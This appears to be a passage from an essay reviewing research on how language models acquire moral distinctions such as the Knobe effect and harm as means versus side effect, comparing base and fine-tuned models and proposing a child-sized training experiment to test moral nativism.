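Haslett and colleagues' results are evidence against shared structure as the explanation in such cases. Chinese and American people disagree about casual sex and corporal punishment, and Chinese models' answers are closer to the Americans'. The dominance of English would explain this, since about half of the text on the web is in English by one estimate. So would fine-tuning, since developers train models to be harmless, and avoiding harm is the main concern of the care foundation. Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of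 DeepSeek. The Chinese models would then have learned American answers from the American models, however those models acquired them.

Several results suggest that English text is not the whole explanation. Kirgis found that models from the same developer tended to give similar answers, although every developer in that study presumably relies heavily on English text. Fine-tuning could explain this, but so could the different texts developers choose for initial training, and Kirgis could not separate the two. Llama 3.1 70B's preference for saving women was far stronger than the worldwide average, and its answers were further from people's in English than in Chinese. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models may pick up principles such as "women and children first" from text and apply them too rigidly. In that case, the text would express the norm more strongly than people's choices do.

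Changes between versions of the same model are better evidence for fine-tuning, because web text changes little in a few months. bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who were crossing legally in March 2023, with an effect size of 0.7, but had almost no such preference by June. Label bias is unlikely to explain this, since Takemoto's cases balanced the labels for legal and illegal crossing. They also report that an update changed Gemini 1.5 Flash from strongly favouring passengers to strongly favouring pedestrians. This is much weaker evidence, because passengers and pedestrians had fixed labels in Takemoto's original cases. If the later cases kept this flaw, the model may only have switched which label it chose more often.

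Jin and colleagues tested one effect of fine-tuning by altering four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B, to suppress their tendency to refuse. The altered models refused less often, and their answers came closer to people's. So training models to refuse can make their moral preferences look less human than they are. But the alteration left the rest of the fine-tuning in place, so the result doesn't show that the remaining preferences came from the text the models were first trained on. Experiments that compare base models with their fine-tuned versions test this more directly.

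Even if a model drew the means/side-effect distinction in all 107 languages, that would be much weaker evidence for universal moral grammar than people in 107 societies drawing it. A model can learn the distinction from English text and apply it in Zulu, so its answers in different languages are not independent.

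## How training shapes a model's moral distinctions

Researchers can learn where a model's moral distinction comes from by testing the model before and after fine-tuning. A distinction that the base model already draws must come from its training text or the network's design. If the distinction appears only after fine-tuning, the model probably either learned it from the developer's examples and ratings or already had it and began to express it because of them.

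### Bill's gadget

The most detailed comparison is of the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a bad side effect more intentional than a good one, as they did with the company chairman. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tests base and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on 80 short stories, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates how intentionally Bill caused the deaths, from 0 to 10.

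In an earlier study, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), GPT-3.5 gave nearly uniform answers, assigning the harmful chairman "a lot of blame" in every run and the helpful one "a lot of praise" in 516 of 520. Raimondi and colleagues added some randomness to the replies and collected 283 answers to each question. The table compares the average ratings with those of 22 people who had judged 20 of the stories in another study.

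| | Harmful effect | Helpful effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama, base | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral, base | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma, base | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap in all three models and in three others of different sizes. In the largest, Gemma 2 27B, the gap grew from 0.39 to 6.07, nearly twice the human gap. The fine-tuned models in the table show an effect in the same direction as people do, but not at the same level, since they rated helpful effects as more intentional than people did.

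The base models' ratings are hard to interpret. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so they may continue the prompt with a number that has little to do with the story. Such guessing would produce similar averages for both kinds of story, near the middle of the scale. The published spreads also suggest guessing. Each run's average covers 40 answers, and for base models these averages had a standard deviation of about 0.62. If the answers within a run were independent, single answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 0.62 × √40, or 3.9 points. Picking whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random would give 3.2.

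Raimondi and colleagues used only stories about side effects. A simple, useful control would add stories in which the agent plainly wants the harm and others in which he plainly causes it by accident. A base model that rated these alike would not be judging intention at all. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which compares base and fine-tuned versions of the model OLMo-3, has a related problem. A base model can only continue plain text, and that format gives inaccurate measurements of fine-tuned models, so the paper presents its base-model figure as a description rather than a validated comparison.

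### Replacing a layer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Raimondi and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, averaged them separately for the harmful and the helpful stories, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference was small in every layer of the base models but large in the middle and late layers of the fine-tuned models.

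Larger activations in late layers could explain why the differences appeared there, but not why they were larger after fine-tuning. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that activations in a small model grew about eightfold from early to late layers, so a difference of the same relative size looks bigger in a late layer.

Raimondi and colleagues tested whether the activations produce the effect by running each story through both versions of a model. They replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the base model's, let the remaining fine-tuned layers finish the answer, and repeated this for every layer. Replacing the activations at the most effective layer reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma. The altered models' average scores on four general tests changed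 by no more than 1.5 percentage points, although Mistral's score fell almost ten points on a test of truthfulness and rose six on a test of knowledge.

The intervention doesn't establish Raimondi and colleagues' conclusion that the effect sits in a small set of layers. A layer's activations depend on everything computed in the layers below it, so replacing them at layer 15 with the base model's discards what every fine-tuned layer up to that point computed. The result shows that the upper fine-tuned layers cannot produce the effect without the lower ones. The gap would also be zero if the altered model gave every story the same rating, so the control with intended and accidental harm would be useful here too.

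### What base models already contain

The researchers think the asymmetry is latent in the text that base models learn from. Predicting text does not require consistent judgments, but fine-tuning rewards consistent answers that people like, which they think brings the asymmetry out. If they are right, fine-tuning amplified an existing distinction.

Other research on activations fits this explanation. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) had already reported a "moral direction" in BERT, an early base model. This direction is a line through the space of activations that runs from things one shouldn't do to things one should. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* compares seven base models with their fine-tuned versions and looks in both for a direction corresponding to each of five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. In every base model,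 each of the five directions helped identify Reddit posts that raised its concern, though the weakest did only slightly better than chance.

The same study then pushed the activations along each direction and measured how far the model's answers to a moral questionnaire moved. An equal push moved the answers of the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B about 3.5 times as far as those of its base model. So the base model, which showed almost no Knobe effect, did contain moral information, but that information had less influence on its answers than in the fine-tuned version. For Mistral 7B the ratio was about 20, but in the Qwen family the base models responded two to four times as strongly as the fine-tuned ones.

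Information about moral differences appears early in training. Reblitz-Richardson trained simple classifiers to detect these differences from the activations of OLMo-2 1B at 37 points during the model's training. After 1,000 steps of the model's training, the classifiers could distinguish "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman." After about 5,000, they could also distinguish sentences in which the moral difference depends on context, such as lying to one's parents to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. But by then the model had been trained on more than 10 billion words and pieces of words, hundreds of times what a child hears by the age of five.

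### Good deeds and good grammar

If moral rules are specific to morality, moral judgment should depend on its own mechanism. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral value separate from other kinds of value. They described 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and wrote four versions of each description with more and more grammatical errors. A second set of sentences mentioned an object with a known price, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

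Many models confused moral goodness with grammatical correctness. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" −3.77 for grammar, although the sentence has no errors. An equally correct sentence about paying for clean water got 9.29. The table shows how closely six models' ratings of grammar and price followed people's moral ratings, although morality should not have affected either.

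| Model | Grammar ratings | Price ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Morality influenced the models' judgments of grammar and price, with little influence in the other direction. The models' moral ratings had correlations above 0.9 with people's ratings.

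Cho and colleagues then found a moral direction in the activations of three models and reversed each sentence's position along it while the model was rating grammar or price. Both kinds of rating improved, evidently because moral information had been interfering with them. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The overlap between the directions appeared in both base and fine-tuned versions, so fine-tuning cannot be its only cause. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the word "good", which people apply to deeds, sentences and watches.

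These models therefore have no sealed-off moral mechanism, since moral information affects judgments to which it is irrelevant. The mechanism is still fairly separate in another sense, because grammar and price barely affected the moral ratings, and altering the moral direction did not change ratings of animals' size. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also found that the directions for six moral concerns share a component and overlap more than the directions for comparable non-moral concepts do. Models start without a moral mechanism but seem to develop one that is partly specific to morality. A specialized moral mechanism in adult humans could also be learned, so finding one would not show that it was innate.

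In the Knobe effect, moral value influences people's judgments of intention, but it does not influence their judgments of grammar. In a fine-tuned model, the effect might be one more result of a general mixing of moral value into other judgments, with little connection to how people understand intention. Gemma 2 9B and 27B had the largest Knobe effects and also mixed up morality and grammar, though two related models are very weak evidence. Reversing the moral direction while a model rates Bill's intention would test this explanation directly.

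### From models to innateness

Even a perfect account of how models acquire moral distinctions would not automatically apply to people. The argument that connects the two runs like this:

1. A learner starts without innate moral rules.
2. Its experience is no more informative about morality than a child's.
3. It comes to distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect.
4. So a learner can acquire the distinction from such experience without innate moral rules.
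5. So the fact that children acquire it does not show that they have innate moral rules.

This is a valid argument against the claim that children's experience contains too little evidence for them to learn the distinction. It does not show that children lack innate rules, because they might have such rules even if they could have learned the distinction without them.

Linguists have been debating the same inference about grammar. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) separates two nativist claims. The stronger one is that no learner could acquire a grammar from examples without innate knowledge to narrow the options. Its supporters often cite a theorem that E. Mark Gold proved in 1967, but the theorem rests on assumptions that real language learning does not meet. Language models also look like counterexamples to the claim. The weaker claim is that children don't get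 enough evidence to learn a grammar without innate knowledge. A model trained on trillions of words cannot refute that, so Millière considers it premature to say that language models have refuted Chomsky.

The moral debate concerns only the weaker claim. Mikhail concluded that moral knowledge "may be innate", not that nobody could learn it. The success of large models is therefore even less relevant here than in linguistics.

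Millière adds that researchers can learn more from a model's success than from its failure. A text-only model has never seen anyone cry or been scolded for hitting a sister. If it learns a distinction without such experiences, a child who has them should be able to learn it too. If it fails, the lack of such experiences may be the reason.

### A test with child-sized amounts of text

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* tests the weaker claim about grammar. The researchers trained small networks of the same type as GPT-2 on 10, 30 and 50 million words, a range based on estimates of what children hear by age five. About three quarters of the text was speech. They removed every sentence that directly illustrated the rules they were testing. They then checked whether the networks assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of thousands of sentence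 pairs, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

| What the network has to get right | 10 million words | 50 million words | 50 million, examples restored | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Will the man who did read the book leave?" | 56% | 54% | 54% | 80% (ages 4 to 5) |
| Whom "herself" can refer to | 53% | 65% | 62% | 89% (age 6) |
| Ruling out "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" and similar questions | 68% | 72% | 76% | 78% to 93% (ages 4 to 5) |
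| When "want to" can become "wanna" | 78% | 85% | 75% | |

The networks beat chance on all four rules, so they must have learned something from indirect evidence. But on yes/no questions, one of the classic examples in the debate, they were right only slightly more than half the time, scoring 52% when trained on 100 million words with no sentences removed. Restoring the direct examples made no consistent difference. The children improved much faster with age than the networks did with more text, though this comparison is loose because the children did different tasks.

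The researchers also tested three built-in biases. One made the network attend mainly to nearby words at first and gradually take in more, as a child with a growing memory might. The biases improved grammar in general but did not reliably help with the four rules. The researchers conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to these generalizations, though learning as efficiently as children do would require something the networks lacked.

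### Three replies from the nativist

A moral nativist can object that models are trained on far more words than any child hears. This objection is decisive for the models in the Knobe study. The state-of-the-art models that Millière discusses were trained on 10,000 to 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

*Mini Minds* (2023) is the nearest thing to a moral test of models trained on a child-sized amount of text. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin trained two small models on 10 million words and tested them on ETHICS, a collection of moral questions. Zlata, which was given a few worked examples, scored between 50% and 53% on four of the five tasks, about as well as guessing, and 72% on a task about virtues. Bebeshka, which they fine-tuned for the tasks, scored between 65% and 74% on the four it was tested on. The tasks did not separate means from side effects, and the fine-tuning trained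 Bebeshka on moral verdicts. Researchers have since built better child-sized collections of text, but have used them mainly to study grammar.

Another objection is that the models' training text already contains human moral judgments, including discussions of trolley problems. Training a model only on older text partly solves this problem. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* is a base model trained on 260 billion words and pieces of words of English published before 1931, decades before Foot's tram driver and Knobe's chairman. Its developers also provide a modern model of the same design for comparison. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists similar models whose texts end as early as 1875. Researchers have already asked talkie for moral verdicts. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) records its answers to 12 questions to see whether people could predict them, but the study was not designed to test double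 effect. Text from before 1931 also presumably includes Catholic theology and murder trials, so a model could still have learned the principle of double effect from explicit statements of it.

Ordinary moral judgments in the training text are less of a problem, because children hear those too. Similarly, it is no objection to a model of grammar that it learns from grammatical sentences. The text would undermine the comparison with children if it stated the rule, or gave verdicts on matched cases, more often than a child would ever hear. Even so, a model that learns from people's judgments can show how a distinction passes from one generation to the next, but not why people first made it.

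The remaining objection is that fine-tuning teaches verdicts directly. If the Knobe effect really appears only after fine-tuning, models learn it from people who reward the right answers. Training on old text doesn't fully avoid this problem. Talkie's developers fine-tuned one version on etiquette manuals, among other books, and then used another language model to judge its replies, and that model could have passed on its own moral preferences. But parents also teach children verdicts, so a fair comparison can include fine-tuning as long as it leaves out the distinction being tested. If a model learned only that hitting and stealing are wrong, and then judged Ned more harshly than Oscar, it would have gone beyond what it was taught, much as Nichols thinks children do.

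The form of the training text may also matter. Reblitz-Richardson further trained OLMo-2 1B on bare statements such as "Stealing is wrong", on moral stories, or on ordinary text. A classifier could then detect moral differences in the model's activations equally well in all three cases. But a little random noise hid these differences in 10 of the 16 layers after training on bare statements, compared with 6 or 7 after training on the other texts.

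### The experiment that would answer all three

An experiment could meet all three objections by borrowing the design of the grammar study:

1. **Text.** Train several networks on 10 to 50 million words of the kind children hear.
2. **Filtering.** Remove trolley problems, statements of the principle of double effect, and passages in which someone judges harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. Keep ordinary scoldings. Train a second set of networks with the removed passages restored.
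3. **Questions.** Use no fine-tuning. After each story, compare the probabilities of two endings, such as "That was very naughty" and "That was all right".
4. **Stories.** Write pairs like Ned's and Oscar's about balls, dogs and spilled paint. Add pairs that contrast deliberate with accidental harm, to check that the network can follow a story.
5. **A reversed rule.** Train another set of networks on text in which people condemn side effects more than means, and compare how quickly they learn.

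The reversed moral rule is similar to the "impossible languages" discussed in linguistics. Some of Chomsky's supporters argue that a network would learn a language impossible for humans as easily as a real one, and so is no guide to how people learn. Millière describes experiments by Kallini and colleagues in which GPT-2 models learned English more efficiently than scrambled versions of it. If networks learned the reversed moral rule as easily as the usual one, learning alone would not explain why the usual one is so common.

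Nobody appears to have run this experiment, and the existing collections of text would need changes first. The child-sized text in the grammar study includes stories that an AI system wrote. That may be acceptable in a study of grammar, but in a moral experiment the stories could introduce a fine-tuned model's moral verdicts into the text.

If the networks succeeded, nativists would find the result hard to explain away, because the networks would have learned the distinction from about as many words as a child hears, without trolley problems or a teacher. Failure would be evidence for nativism only if the networks could tell deliberate from accidental harm and still treated the Ned and Oscar cases alike. Networks trained on 10 million words may not be able to tell deliberate from accidental harm, since they can barely tell a well-formed question from a jumbled one.
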